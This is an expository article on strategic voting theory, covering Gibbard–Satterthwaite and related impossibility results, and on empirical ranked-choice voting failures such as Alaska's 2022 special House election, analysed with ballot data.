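If A wins, everyone outside G1 prefers C to A, so G1 can force A and therefore any option. If B wins, everyone outside G2 prefers A to B, so G2 can force any option. Everyone in G1 and G2 prefers B to C, so if C won, the other voters could force C. But G1 and G2 together can force A, so C cannot win.

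By step two, all the voters together can force any option. Repeatedly splitting this group leaves a single voter with that power, who is therefore a dictator.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees only that at least one voter could gain by lying in at least one profile. It does not show how common such profiles are, which has to be estimated from simulations and ballot records.

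The theorem is also about voters acting alone. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2020) gives a stylized version of Florida's presidential vote in 2000. Bush is first on 49 percent of ballots, Gore on 40 percent and Nader on 11 percent, and all of Nader's supporters prefer Gore to Bush. If they had all voted for Gore, he would have won by 51 to 49, but no single Nader supporter could have changed the result. Changing the result as a group in this way is called coalitional manipulation, and it can be possible even when no voter could gain by voting dishonestly alone.

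The theorem also doesn't assume that anyone knows enough to lie successfully. The A supporter who buried B needed to know that A trailed by exactly one point. Suppose all three A supporters expect the other two voters to rank B, C, A, and all three report A, C, B. If the other two actually rank C, B, A, then C, the A supporters' last choice, wins with 7 points to A's 6 and B's 2. A would have won if all three had voted honestly.

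Voters with less information sometimes have no safe way to lie. Endriss considers voters who submit a false ballot only if, given what they know, it could help them and could not hurt them. If such voters know only who would win, they have no reason to lie under antiplurality, which elects the option that the fewest voters rank last. Endriss says results of this kind are still limited.

In this literature, "manipulation" just means misreporting one's preferences strategically, as *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* makes explicit. It doesn't necessarily make the outcome worse. In the Borda example, misreporting led to the election of A, which three of the five voters ranked first. The stronger reasons to want honesty are that voters shouldn't have to spend effort guessing what others will do, and that when many of them guess badly, the ballots no longer show what voters want.

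### Ballots that ask for more than a ranking

Scores and approvals avoid Arrow's theorem under some assumptions, but they don't avoid this problem. Gibbard's 1973 theorem covers any procedure in which each person picks an action and the combination of actions determines the outcome. The actions can be rankings, scores, approvals or moves in a negotiation. He called such a procedure a *game form*. A person has a dominant strategy if one action is at least as good for them as any other, no matter what other people do. If chance plays no role and at least three outcomes are possible, only a dictatorship can guarantee that everyone has a dominant strategy, whatever their preferences.

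The result follows from the theorem about rankings. Suppose a procedure gave everyone a dominant strategy. We could then ask people for their rankings and play the dominant strategy for each ranking on that person's behalf. Nobody could gain by giving us a false ranking, so this would be a strategyproof ranked voting rule. All the original outcomes would still be possible, since if everyone ranks an outcome first, their dominant strategies must produce it. By the theorem about rankings, the rule would be a dictatorship.

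Suppose voters score each option from 0 to 10 and the highest total wins. One voter's sincere scores are 10 for comply, 6 for warn and 0 for refuse. If the other ballots give comply 20 points, warn 28 and refuse 10, warn beats comply by 34 to 30 when the voter scores sincerely, but comply wins if the voter lowers warn to 0. If the other ballots give comply 10 points, warn 24 and refuse 28, warn beats refuse by 30 to 28 when the voter scores sincerely, but lowering warn to 0 makes refuse, the voter's last choice, win. No ballot is best in both cases, so the voter has to guess how everyone else will vote.

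### Letting chance decide

The theorem does not cover rules that use chance, so it leaves open whether a lottery would help. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) studies rules that use voters' rankings to assign each option a probability. Voters compare lotteries by expected utility, and a rule is strategyproof if no voter, whatever their utilities, can gain by misreporting their ranking.

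Gibbard's proof starts with the effect of swapping two neighboring options on one ballot. Under a strategyproof rule, the swap can move probability only between those two options, and never away from the one that went up. If it changed the chances of any other option, a voter with certain utilities would gain by making or undoing the swap.

RCV fails this test even when officials break ties by lot. In the nine-ballot example, four voters rank comply first, then warn, then refuse; three rank refuse, warn, comply; and two rank warn, refuse, comply. RCV elects refuse. If one comply supporter swaps comply and warn, each option has three first choices, and the lot decides which is eliminated. Warn wins if comply or refuse is eliminated, and refuse wins if warn is eliminated. The voter has replaced a certain win for refuse, their last choice, with a two-thirds chance of warn. The swap moved probability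 from refuse to warn, although it didn't change refuse's position on the ballot.

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over rules of two types. A *unilateral* rule uses only one voter's ballot, and a *duple* rule can elect only one of two options fixed in advance. In *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978), Gibbard extended the result to procedures with other kinds of ballot, as long as there are finitely many players, strategies and options.

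Random dictatorship is a lottery over unilateral rules. It draws one voter at random and enacts that voter's first choice. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it should name their favorite. Gibbard's other main example draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. The two methods give very different results on the nine ballots:

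| Method | Comply | Warn | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a voter | 4/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 |
| Draw a pair, then take a majority vote | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Drawing a pair looks better here because the Condorcet winner wins whenever it is in the pair, though with ten options the chance of that is only one in five. The method can also elect an option that every voter ranks below another. If every voter ranks A first, B second and C third, B wins whenever the pair drawn is B and C.

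To rule out such results, we can require that an option never wins if every voter prefers the same other option to it. Hugo Sonnenschein showed that, with three or more options, the only strategyproof rules that meet this requirement are lotteries over dictators. If the rule must also treat voters alike, the only possibility is random dictatorship, in which each voter has an equal chance of being drawn.

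Random dictatorship is attractive partly because a faction with a third of the voters has a third of the chance of getting its way, and adding near-copies of an option can't increase that chance. Its main weakness is that it can pass over a good compromise. Suppose half the voters value comply at 1 and refuse at 0, the other half have the opposite values, and everyone values warn at 0.9. Warn is nobody's first choice, so random dictatorship never chooses it, and everyone gets an expected utility of 0.5 instead of 0.9. Gibbard proved that a strategyproof rule that always avoids this kind of loss must give all the power to one fixed voter.

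He concluded that lotteries over unilateral and duple rules are "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". That seems right for a single high-stakes choice, where one person with terrible judgment could decide the outcome. It is less persuasive for a long series of small choices, where good and bad draws tend to balance.

### Rules that allow ties

Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, address another gap in the original theorem, which assumes that ties never happen. Gibbard's work on lotteries covers ties broken by a known random device, but voters may disagree about how a tie will be broken. For example, when the US House of Representatives had to settle the presidential election of 1824, the outcome surprised some voters more than others.

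Their theorem concerns rules that return a set of tied winners. In Endriss's version, an optimistic voter judges a set by its best member and a pessimistic voter judges it by its worst. If there are at least three options, each option can win outright under some combination of ballots, and neither optimists nor pessimists can ever gain by lying, then there is a voter whose first choice is among the winners every time, however everyone votes.

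Such a voter is much weaker than a dictator, because the set may contain many other options. One rule that meets the conditions returns every option that anyone ranks first, which gives every voter this power. But on the nine ballots, this rule leaves all three options tied.

The result also depends on what counts as a gain. Duggan and Schwartz discuss a more demanding definition, under which a false ballot counts as manipulation only if a voter with fixed utilities would gain from it whatever the odds in the tie-break. Under that definition, with three voters and three options, a rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise declares a three-way tie, can't be manipulated. Allowing ties can therefore prevent manipulation in this sense, but only if people accept not knowing how ties will be resolved.

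### Rules that return a whole ranking

Some uses, including training a reward model, need more than a winner. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) asks whether a rule that returns a full ranking can be strategyproof. Answering this requires knowing how voters compare rankings, and Lederer assumes they want the group's ranking to be as close as possible to their own. Closeness is measured by the Kemeny distance, the number of pairs of options that two rankings order differently.

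The theorem says that no rule can meet these three conditions:

- **Anonymity.** The result doesn't depend on who submitted which ballot.
- **Unanimity.** This is another name for the Pareto condition.
- **Strategyproofness.** No voter can bring the group's ranking closer to their own by lying.

It holds for five or more options when the number of voters is even, and for four options when the number of voters is a multiple of four.

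The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from the ballots. With suitable tie-breaking, it is strategyproof for up to three options, but not for four. Suppose five voters rank *abcd*, *cdab*, *dbac*, *bcda* and *adcb*. The rule returns *dabc*, which differs from the fourth voter's ranking, *bcda*, on four pairs. If that voter instead reports *cbda*, the rule returns *cdab*, which differs from their true ranking on only three.

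Lederer proved the theorem with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. With five options and two voters, there are 14,400 profiles, and the rule could return any of 120 rankings for each. The formula requires the rule to return exactly one ranking for each profile, respect unanimity and never reward a lie. It also builds in anonymity by treating profiles that differ only in who cast which ballot as the same. It has 227,880 variables and more than 59 million clauses, and the solver showed in less than a minute that no rule satisfies it. A second run covered four options and four voters.

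Short arguments extend these two cases to more options and more voters. We could turn a rule that worked for six options into one for five by adding a sixth option at the bottom of every ballot and deleting it from the result. We could turn a rule that worked for ten voters into one for two by counting each ballot five times.

Even for five options and two voters, the shortest written proof Lederer found is more than 20 pages long and applies strategyproofness over 3,000 times. So Lederer also had the whole theorem checked in Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a proof from the axioms.

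The conclusion is weaker than Gibbard and Satterthwaite's in two ways. It excludes only rules that treat voters alike, and there are known rules without a dictator that meet the other two conditions. It also doesn't cover every odd number of voters, since the computer found rules that satisfy all three conditions with four options and three or five voters. Lederer gets an impossibility for five or more options and any odd number of voters from three up by strengthening unanimity. The stronger condition, which is mild in a large electorate, requires the group to rank A above B whenever all voters but one do.

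Lederer also measured the most a voter can gain by lying, as the ratio of the number of pairs on which the group agrees with the voter after a lie to the number after an honest ballot. Under Borda and similar scoring rules, this ratio has no limit, because a voter who disagrees with the group on every pair can sometimes win agreement on a few by lying. With ten options, the ratio is between 35 and 45 for the Kemeny rule and 8 for a rule that orders options by the worst rank any voter gives them. But the worst-rank rule gives a lot of influence to whoever dislikes an option most.

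### When honesty is safe

With only two options, majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option a voter likes less can only help that option win. But somebody has to choose the two options, and in a majority cycle that choice can determine the result.

A group can also split a decision into several yes-or-no votes. Stanford's textbook chapter explains that this is strategyproof if each voter's opinion of one item doesn't depend on which others pass, but can be inefficient. Suppose three people vote on whether to add three principles to a constitution. Each person values a different principle at +3 and the other two at −1. Every principle fails two votes to one, although adopting all three would leave each person better off by 1.

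When preferences are single-peaked, the median rule gives voters no reason to misreport them. Suppose five people choose a level of caution from 0 to 10, and their ideal levels are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. The median is 5. The person who wants 8 gains nothing by saying 10, because the median stays at 5, and saying 3 would lower it to 3. If the group used the average instead, honest answers would give 5.4, and the same person could raise the result to 5.8 by saying 10.

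In 1980 Moulin generalized the rule by adding phantom votes, fixed in advance, and taking the median of all the votes, real and phantom. With two phantoms at 0 and two at 10, the five people get their ordinary median, 5. With all four at 0, they get 2, the lowest level anyone asked for. A group can therefore favor one end of the scale without giving anyone a reason to lie.

This protection holds only when preferences are single-peaked. In the three-voter cycle, the favorites are comply, warn and refuse, so the median is warn. But the voter who ranks refuse, comply, warn can report "comply" as their favorite, which moves the median to comply and gives them their second choice instead of their last.

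Payments offer a further possibility. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, people report what each option is worth to them in money. The group picks the option with the highest total, and each person pays the amount by which their presence reduces the total value that everyone else gets. Suppose three people report these values, in dollars:

| Person | Comply | Warn | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
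| First | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Third | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 70 | 60 |

Warn wins. Without the first person, refuse would have won. Refuse is worth 60 in total to the other two and warn is worth 50, so the first person pays the difference of 10 and comes out ahead by 10. If that person exaggerated by reporting 100 for comply, comply would win, but they would owe 60 for an outcome worth 50 to them. Reporting honestly is each person's best choice because their payoff rises and falls with the group's true total.

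The mechanism avoids the theorem by assuming a lot about people's preferences, in particular that everyone values money in the same simple way whichever option wins. It also measures strength of feeling by willingness to pay, so a rich person's mild preference can outweigh a poor person's urgent one.

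## One election examined: Alaska's 2022 vote for the US House

Alaska first used RCV on August 16, 2022, in a special election for its only US House seat. Don Young, a Republican who had held the seat since 1973, had died in March. The three candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat and former state legislator; Sarah Palin, a Republican who had been governor and a candidate for vice president; and Nick Begich, also a Republican. Peltola won. The state published the rankings on every scanned ballot, so anyone can recount the election under another rule or work out what would have happened if some people had voted differently.

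Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, sorted the 188,582 ballots into nine types:

| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | Nobody else listed | All ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

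A ballot that ranks two candidates has the same effect as one that also ranks the remaining candidate third, so the table combines them. Clelland tallied the ballots independently in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) and got the same nine totals.

Peltola had 75,799 first-choice votes, Palin 58,973 and Begich 53,810. Nobody had a majority, so officials eliminated Begich. Of his ballots, 27,053 went to Palin, 15,467 went to Peltola and 11,290 listed no usable next choice. Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026.

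### Begich beats each of the others head to head

Begich's 53,810 supporters preferred him to Peltola, and so did the 34,049 Palin supporters who ranked him second. That makes 87,859 votes. Peltola gets her own 75,799 first choices plus 3,652 from Palin supporters, or 79,451. Against Palin, Begich gets 53,810 plus 47,407 from Peltola's supporters, and wins by 101,217 to 63,618. He was therefore the Condorcet winner, and RCV eliminated him first. (A later paper, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, prints 93,052 for Begich's total against Peltola, but the figures in its own table add up to 87,888.)

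The comparison between Begich and Peltola leaves out the 21,272 people who listed only Palin. Begich led by 8,408 votes, so including these people would have put Peltola ahead only if at least about 70 percent of them preferred her. Among Palin supporters who did list a second choice, 90 percent chose Begich.

Scholars call this pattern "center squeeze". A candidate whom most voters find acceptable is eliminated early because rivals on either side have more first choices. Begich was the second choice on 81,456 ballots, more than Palin and Peltola combined, and only 8,297 ballots ranked both of them above him. RCV counted none of those second choices because Palin and Peltola both survived to the last round. Begich was in the same position as "warn" in the nine-ballot example.

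Center squeeze is one reason to expect Condorcet rules to elect more moderate candidates than RCV. But McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) find in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* that most of the difference disappears in models where many voters leave their rankings incomplete. In Alaska, Begich was the Condorcet winner even though about 30 percent of voters listed only one candidate.

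The count also shows a *spoiler effect*, in which removing a losing candidate changes the winner. If Palin had not run and voters' rankings of the other candidates had stayed the same, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 votes to 79,451. Palin changed the result even though she lost head to head to both of them. Graham-Squire and McCune compare this to a group that chooses Begich over Peltola, then switches to Peltola on hearing that Palin is also available.

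RCV keeps a minor candidate with a few percent of the vote from being a spoiler, because that candidate is eliminated early and the ballots transfer to their next choices. Supporters often promise that it will end spoilers, but Palin had enough first choices to outlast Begich, so he was eliminated before her supporters' second choices could help him.

### Three changes that would have elected Begich

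Begich received 5,163 fewer first-choice votes than Palin. If he had finished ahead of her, he would have faced Peltola in the last round. Each change in this table puts him in that round by altering some of the ballots cast for Palin.

| Change | Begich, first choices | Palin, first choices | Peltola, first choices | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53,810 | 58,973 | 75,799 | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 |
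| 6,000 Palin-only voters switch to Peltola, Palin | 53,810 | 52,973 | 81,799 | Begich 87,859, Peltola 85,451 |
| 6,000 Palin, Begich, Peltola voters stay home | 53,810 | 52,973 | 75,799 | Begich 81,859, Peltola 79,451 |
| 2,600 Palin, Begich, Peltola voters rank Begich first | 56,410 | 56,373 | 75,799 | Begich 87,859, Peltola 79,451 |

If 6,000 Palin-only voters switch to Peltola, the result is a monotonicity failure. Peltola gains first choices but loses the election, because the switch eliminates Palin, whom she could beat, and leaves her facing Begich, whom she could not. Hyman, Otis and colleagues (2023), in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*, put the smallest switch that would have this effect at 5,164 voters. If more than 8,408 Palin-only voters had switched, Peltola would have had enough support to beat Begich too.

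In their later paper, Graham-Squire and McCune find it hard to believe that anyone would deliberately try to cause such a result. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, reply that it could happen without anyone intending it. A good debate or a late advertisement could have moved 6,000 people to Peltola and cost her the seat. They add that the reverse may have happened. If 6,000 people who had planned to rank Peltola first and Palin second changed their minds in the last week and listed only Palin, then Peltola won because she lost their support. There is no evidence that this happened, but the ballots can't rule it out, since they record only what people had decided by election day.

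The case in which 6,000 voters stay home is a *no-show paradox*, in which a group of voters gets a result it prefers by not voting. These voters ranked Palin first and Peltola last. Their votes kept Palin ahead of Begich, and Peltola won. If they had stayed home, Begich, their second choice, would have won.

They could also have elected Begich, their second choice, by ranking him first. *Compromise voting* means ranking an acceptable candidate first because one's favorite can't win. Each voter who switches from Palin to Begich narrows Palin's lead over him by two votes, so 2,582 switches would have been enough. This would have been coalitional manipulation, and Begich would still have won if all 34,049 had switched.

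Compromise voting is also harder to plan under RCV than under plurality. Under plurality, voters typically abandon a candidate who is running third, but Palin's supporters would have had to abandon the candidate running second for the one running third. Graham-Squire and McCune nonetheless think that her supporters could have worked this out, because she was so polarizing that she was unlikely to beat Peltola. The same three candidates ran again in November 2022, with a fourth who received less than 2 percent. Palin again finished about 5,000 first choices ahead of Begich, so few of her supporters seem to have concluded that they should switch. By then switching would not have helped them, because Peltola had gained enough support to be the Condorcet winner. The November count showed none of the failures described here.

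The August failures all arose because, with three candidates, RCV decides whom to eliminate by first choices alone and uses the rest of the ballot only afterward. Peltola could beat Palin but not Begich, so she needed Begich to be eliminated first. Anything that lowered Palin's first-choice total, including a gain for Peltola, could leave Peltola facing Begich instead. Such elections are rare in American records. Graham-Squire and McCune attribute this one to a close race and unusual politics, in which two Republicans split their party's vote and a majority found one of them unacceptable.

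### A majority of which ballots?

Peltola's 91,266 votes were 51.5 percent of the ballots still in the count, but 48.4 percent of all ballots. The difference comes from the 11,290 Begich ballots that went to nobody. Ballotpedia's *United States House of Representatives special election in Alaska, 2022* lists 11,243 of them as exhausted and 47 as overvotes, on which the voter gave two candidates the same rank. According to the Alaska Division of Elections' *2022 Special General Election for U.S. Representative* (2022), a ballot is also removed from the count if the voter skips two ranks in a row.

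These ballots probably didn't change the winner. Among Begich supporters who gave a usable second choice, 64 percent chose Palin. If the other 11,290 had split the same way, Palin would have gained about 3,100 votes on Peltola and still lost by about 2,200.

RCV therefore guarantees a majority winner only among the ballots that remain in the last round. Clelland points out that no rule can guarantee more than that when there are more than two candidates, because some voters may have no preference between the leading ones. Begich's 87,859 votes against Peltola were 46.6 percent of all ballots, an even smaller share than Peltola's against Palin.

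### Did the wrong candidate win?

Peltola also wins under plurality, while the Borda count elects Begich, whether unlisted candidates get no points or share the points left over. Under approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, the result depends on how many Alaskans would have approved of a second candidate. Begich overtakes Peltola once slightly more than a third of the voters who listed a second choice also approve of that candidate, assuming the share is the same for every type of ballot. In six St. Louis primaries with three candidates each, voters approved of only 1.1 or 1.2 candidates on average, so Clelland thinks Peltola would probably have won.

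Hyman and colleagues, two of whom work for FairVote, which campaigns for RCV, defend Peltola's victory on principle. They distinguish two ways of comparing a pair of candidates. Broad support counts every ballot that ranks one of the two above the other. *Core support* leaves out voters whose favorite is a third candidate who finished above at least one of the two in the RCV result. Palin finished above Begich, so we leave out her supporters when comparing Begich with Peltola, and Peltola wins by 75,799 to 53,810.

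They base this on freedom of association. A party primary lets only the party's own voters choose its candidate, and they argue that opponents of Donald Trump might likewise want to choose a candidate without interference from his supporters. They also accept monotonicity failures as a consequence. If only supporters of minor candidates can help choose between the major ones, some voters lose influence when a candidate rises from minor to major.

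This explains what RCV rewards, but it is a weak justification. They show that RCV is the only rule that satisfies the core support criterion, but only because the criterion uses RCV's own order of elimination to decide who counts as major. The comparison with a primary also fits badly. This was the final election for a seat that represents Palin's supporters too, and the count did not use the preference between Begich and Peltola that 37,701 of them expressed. A simpler argument for Peltola is that she had by far the most first choices. Graham-Squire and McCune think her supporters would have protested if Begich had won with the fewest first choices, and they conclude that either candidate had a reasonable claim.

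### What RCV guarantees

RCV did not elect Palin, who lost to both opponents head to head, and it never elects such a candidate, even when many ballots are incomplete. It also never elects the candidate with the fewest first choices, but in Alaska that candidate, Begich, was also the Condorcet winner.

A winner can still be weak by other standards. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) gives an example with 19 voters. Six rank the candidates A, B, C; eight rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and one ranks them C, B, A. RCV eliminates C and elects A by ten votes to nine. Yet more voters rank A last than any other candidate, and A has the lowest Borda total, with 16 points to B's 23 and C's 18.

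RCV is also independent of clones. Tideman (1987) introduces the idea in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* with a childhood story. At twelve, he was running for class treasurer against Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If the two friends' supporters had ranked them next to each other, RCV would have eliminated Charlotte and elected Michelle by 23 to 13.

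In any RCV election, an eliminated clone's ballots pass to another clone as long as one remains. Once only one clone is left, it has all the clones' votes, and every rival has the same total as if the other clones had never run. So, apart from ties, the number of clones makes no difference.

This didn't protect the Republicans in Alaska, because Begich and Palin weren't clones. Sixty percent of voters ranked a Republican first, but only 32 percent ranked both Republicans above Peltola, and 15,467 of Begich's supporters ranked Peltola above Palin. If everyone who put one Republican first had put the other second, Palin would have won by 112,783 to 75,799, while plurality would still have elected Peltola. RCV guarantees a Republican win in that case, because it elects a member of a group of candidates whenever more than half of the voters rank every member of the group above everyone outside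 it.

RCV's supporters tend to value its *later-no-harm* guarantee most. Under this guarantee, adding a lower choice to a ballot never hurts a candidate already on it. Woodall (1994), in *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*, explains that the count doesn't use a voter's second choice until the first is out of the race. Palin's voters could therefore neither hurt nor help her by listing Begich second. Borda lacks this protection, because points for a second choice can push that candidate past the first. Some theorists think the protection goes too far, and Woodall reports that Michael Dummett called the property "quite unreasonable".

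Later-no-harm conflicts with always electing the Condorcet winner, as Woodall (1997), in *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules*, proves. The argument needs only 15 voters:

- three list only A, three list only B and three list only C;
- two rank A, C, B; two rank B, A, C; and two rank C, B, A.

This profile is a majority cycle that is symmetric among the three options, so we can assume the rule elects A. If the three voters who listed only A now add B as their second choice, B beats A by seven to five and C by eight to seven. A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner must then elect B, so the three voters lose their favorite because they named a second choice. If the rule had elected B or C instead, the same argument would work with the letters rotated.

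Under RCV, listing a second choice cannot hurt a voter's first choice. This held in Alaska because RCV did not count the second choices of Palin's and Peltola's supporters, even though those choices made Begich the Condorcet winner. The guarantee does not cover the effect of the first choice itself. Palin's supporters did her no harm by listing Begich second, but ranking her first helped to elect Peltola, the candidate they liked least.

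### Condorcet rules can also reward staying home

A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one would have given the seat to Begich, but with more candidates such rules bring back the no-show paradox. Moulin (1988) proved in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox* that with four or more candidates and at least 25 voters, every such rule sometimes gives a voter a better result for staying home. Plurality and Borda avoid the paradox, but they don't always elect the Condorcet winner.

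Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, used a SAT solver to lower the number of voters needed from 25 to 12. With four options, 12 is the exact threshold, because the solver also found a rule that has both properties for up to 11 voters. A small committee could in theory use this rule, which is a table that assigns a winner to each of 1,204,215 possible patterns of head-to-head margins.

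With three options, a rule can meet both conditions for any number of voters. Moulin's example is the maximin rule, which elects the option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad, with a fixed order for breaking ties. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, prove that, among Condorcet rules whose result doesn't change when every ballot is duplicated, only maximin and versions of it with stricter tie-breaking avoid the paradox. On Alaska's ballots, maximin elects Begich. But Alaska's system allows up to four candidates in a general election, and this race had three only because an independent, Al Gross, withdrew. With four candidates, no Condorcet rule could have guaranteed that voters would never get a worse result by voting than by staying home.

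## Ballot records: how often ranked-choice voting fails

The failures in Alaska's August 2022 election would matter little if such failures were very rare. Many other election offices also publish their ballot records, so researchers can use computers to check past elections for the same failures.

Graham-Squire and McCune did this for 182 American elections held between 2004 and 2022, most of them for city offices. They included only elections in which nobody had a majority of first choices, because RCV otherwise stops at the first count and none of these failures can occur. At least 100 other RCV elections did end that way, so the rates for all RCV elections are lower than these:

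| Failure | Elections | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| RCV passes over a Condorcet winner | 2 of 181 | 1.1% |
| Removing losing candidates changes the winner (spoiler effect) | 3 of 182 | 1.6% |
| Ranking the winner higher makes it lose | 3 of 182 | 1.6% |
| Ranking a loser lower makes it win | 2 of 182 | 1.1% |
| Some voters would do better by ranking fewer candidates or staying home | 1 of 182 | 0.5% |
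| Some voters would do better by compromising on their first choice | 7 of 182 | 3.8% |
| The winner finishes without a majority of all ballots cast | 95 of 182 | 52.2% |

(The first row leaves out one election that had no Condorcet winner. The paper's text mentions six compromise failures, but its list contains seven, which matches its rate of 3.8 percent.)

The 18 failures outside the last row come from eight elections. Three of these, in Burlington, Minneapolis and Alaska, account for 13 failures, and the other five have one each. The true numbers could be somewhat higher. When voters leave rankings incomplete, no known formula identifies every monotonicity failure, so the program searches for ballot changes that would produce one and can miss some. It also can't test every group of possible spoilers in a race like the 2013 Minneapolis mayoral election, which had 35 candidates.

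Some of the failures occur only if a precise number of voters change their rankings. In a 2020 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, Engardio lost to Melgar in the last round. Engardio would have won if 800 of his supporters had ranked him second, behind Nguyen, because Melgar would then have finished third and been eliminated. By the paper's vote totals, this works only if between 798 and 802 supporters switch. If fewer switch, Melgar survives and wins, and if more switch, Engardio no longer beats Nguyen.

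Compromise failures are more common, but voters would have trouble exploiting them too. In the 2008 race for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, the final three candidates were Bunney with 118,690 votes, McCarthy with 92,208 and Goings with about 77,400. RCV eliminated Goings, and McCarthy won. If 15,000 Bunney supporters who preferred Goings to McCarthy had ranked Goings first, McCarthy would have finished third and Goings would have won. But if more than about 26,500 had done so, Bunney would have finished third and McCarthy would still have won.

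The count of compromise failures includes only the opportunities that voters missed. If enough of Palin's supporters had compromised by ranking Begich first in 2022, the ballots would look like those of an ordinary election with a popular winner. Because ballots may not show voters' true preferences, a low count could mean either that voters rarely had a reason to compromise or that those who had a reason had already compromised.

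### Burlington, Minneapolis and Oakland

Before Alaska, the best-known failure was the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. The last three candidates were Kurt Wright, a Republican, with 3,297 votes; Bob Kiss, the Progressive incumbent, with 2,982; and Andy Montroll, a Democrat, with 2,554. RCV eliminated Montroll, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. But Montroll was the Condorcet winner. He would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668.

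This was another center squeeze, with Wright as the spoiler. Kiss would also have lost if 750 of Wright's supporters had ranked Kiss first, because Wright would have been eliminated and Montroll would have beaten Kiss in the final round. Burlington later repealed RCV, which shows that even a rare failure can have large consequences.

The 2021 city council election in Minneapolis's second ward failed in a different way, because it had no Condorcet winner. Among the last three candidates, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 19. RCV eliminated Gordon, who had the fewest first choices, and elected Worlobah.

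Worlobah won, but Gordon would have won if Arab had not run. Worlobah would have lost if 456 people who ranked Arab first and Worlobah second had instead ranked Worlobah first and Arab second. Arab would have won if 80 people who ranked Arab first and Gordon second had instead ranked Gordon first and Arab second. RCV is only partly responsible for these problems, because in a majority cycle a majority prefers some other candidate to whoever wins.

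*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) describes a second American cycle, in a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Head to head, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Officials first declared Resnick the winner, then found an error in how their software had applied the rules and declared Hutchinson elected. The error was in the counting rather than the voting rule, but a count with several rounds gives officials more opportunities for this kind of mistake.

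### Why so many winners lack a majority

As in Alaska, these winners fell short because of exhausted ballots. Some voters choose not to rank every candidate, and others can't because some jurisdictions limit how many they may rank. Minneapolis allows three, so a voter facing five or more candidates can't rank them all.

Such limits prevented complete rankings in 72 of Graham-Squire and McCune's elections, and the winner fell short of a majority in 57 of those (79 percent). The winner also fell short in 38 of the other 110 elections (35 percent). The comparison probably overstates the effect of the limits, since elections where they matter also tend to have more candidates. In the most extreme case, a 2010 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the winner finished with 24.3 percent of all ballots.

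A candidate who wins without a majority isn't necessarily the wrong winner. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) examines how often the result would change if every exhausted ballot ranked the remaining candidates. It covers 110 contests: 54 Democratic primaries in New York City in 2021, 52 Alaska elections in 2024 and four Portland city council elections that each filled three seats. For each losing candidate, the paper calculates the smallest number of extra ballots that would have produced a win. If more ballots than that were exhausted, completing them could have changed the result. The paper then estimates how likely this is by completing the ballots at random under several assumptions about voters' missing preferences.

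In 27 of the New York primaries, the runner-up could have won if enough of the exhausted ballots had gone to them, but a different result was likely in only three of the 110 contests: the New York mayoral primary (decided by 0.8 percent), the primary for Queens borough president (0.5 percent) and the race for Alaska's House District 28 (0.1 percent).

Eric Adams won New York's mayoral primary by 7,197 votes over Kathryn Garcia, while 140,202 ballots ranked neither of them. If all those voters had chosen between the two, Garcia would have needed about 52.6 percent of their votes to win. She almost never gets that share when the missing rankings are filled in to match the whole electorate, but she probably wins when each ballot is filled in to match complete ballots with the same first choice. The city's limit of five ranks doesn't explain this, since the result is the same when the filled-in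 ballots stay within the limit.

The second assumption seems more realistic, because a voter's first choice is evidence about their other preferences. But it still treats voters who stopped ranking early as if they agreed with voters who ranked more candidates, and some of those who stopped early may have had no preference between Adams and Garcia. So we can't tell from the ballots whether most voters preferred Garcia.

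### Larger samples

Todd and Volić checked for Condorcet winners in 538 American elections, 28 for officers of the American Psychological Association and 510 for public office between 2004 and 2024. Two elections, in Minneapolis and Oakland, had no Condorcet winner. RCV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in two others, in Burlington and Alaska. It elected the Condorcet winner in the remaining 534, or 99.3 percent of the total.

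Other data contain a few more misses. McCune and Wilson identify two: a 2021 multi-seat city council election in Moab, Utah, and the 2021 mayoral election in Hunters Hill, Australia. The samples overlap heavily, so adding their totals would count many elections twice.

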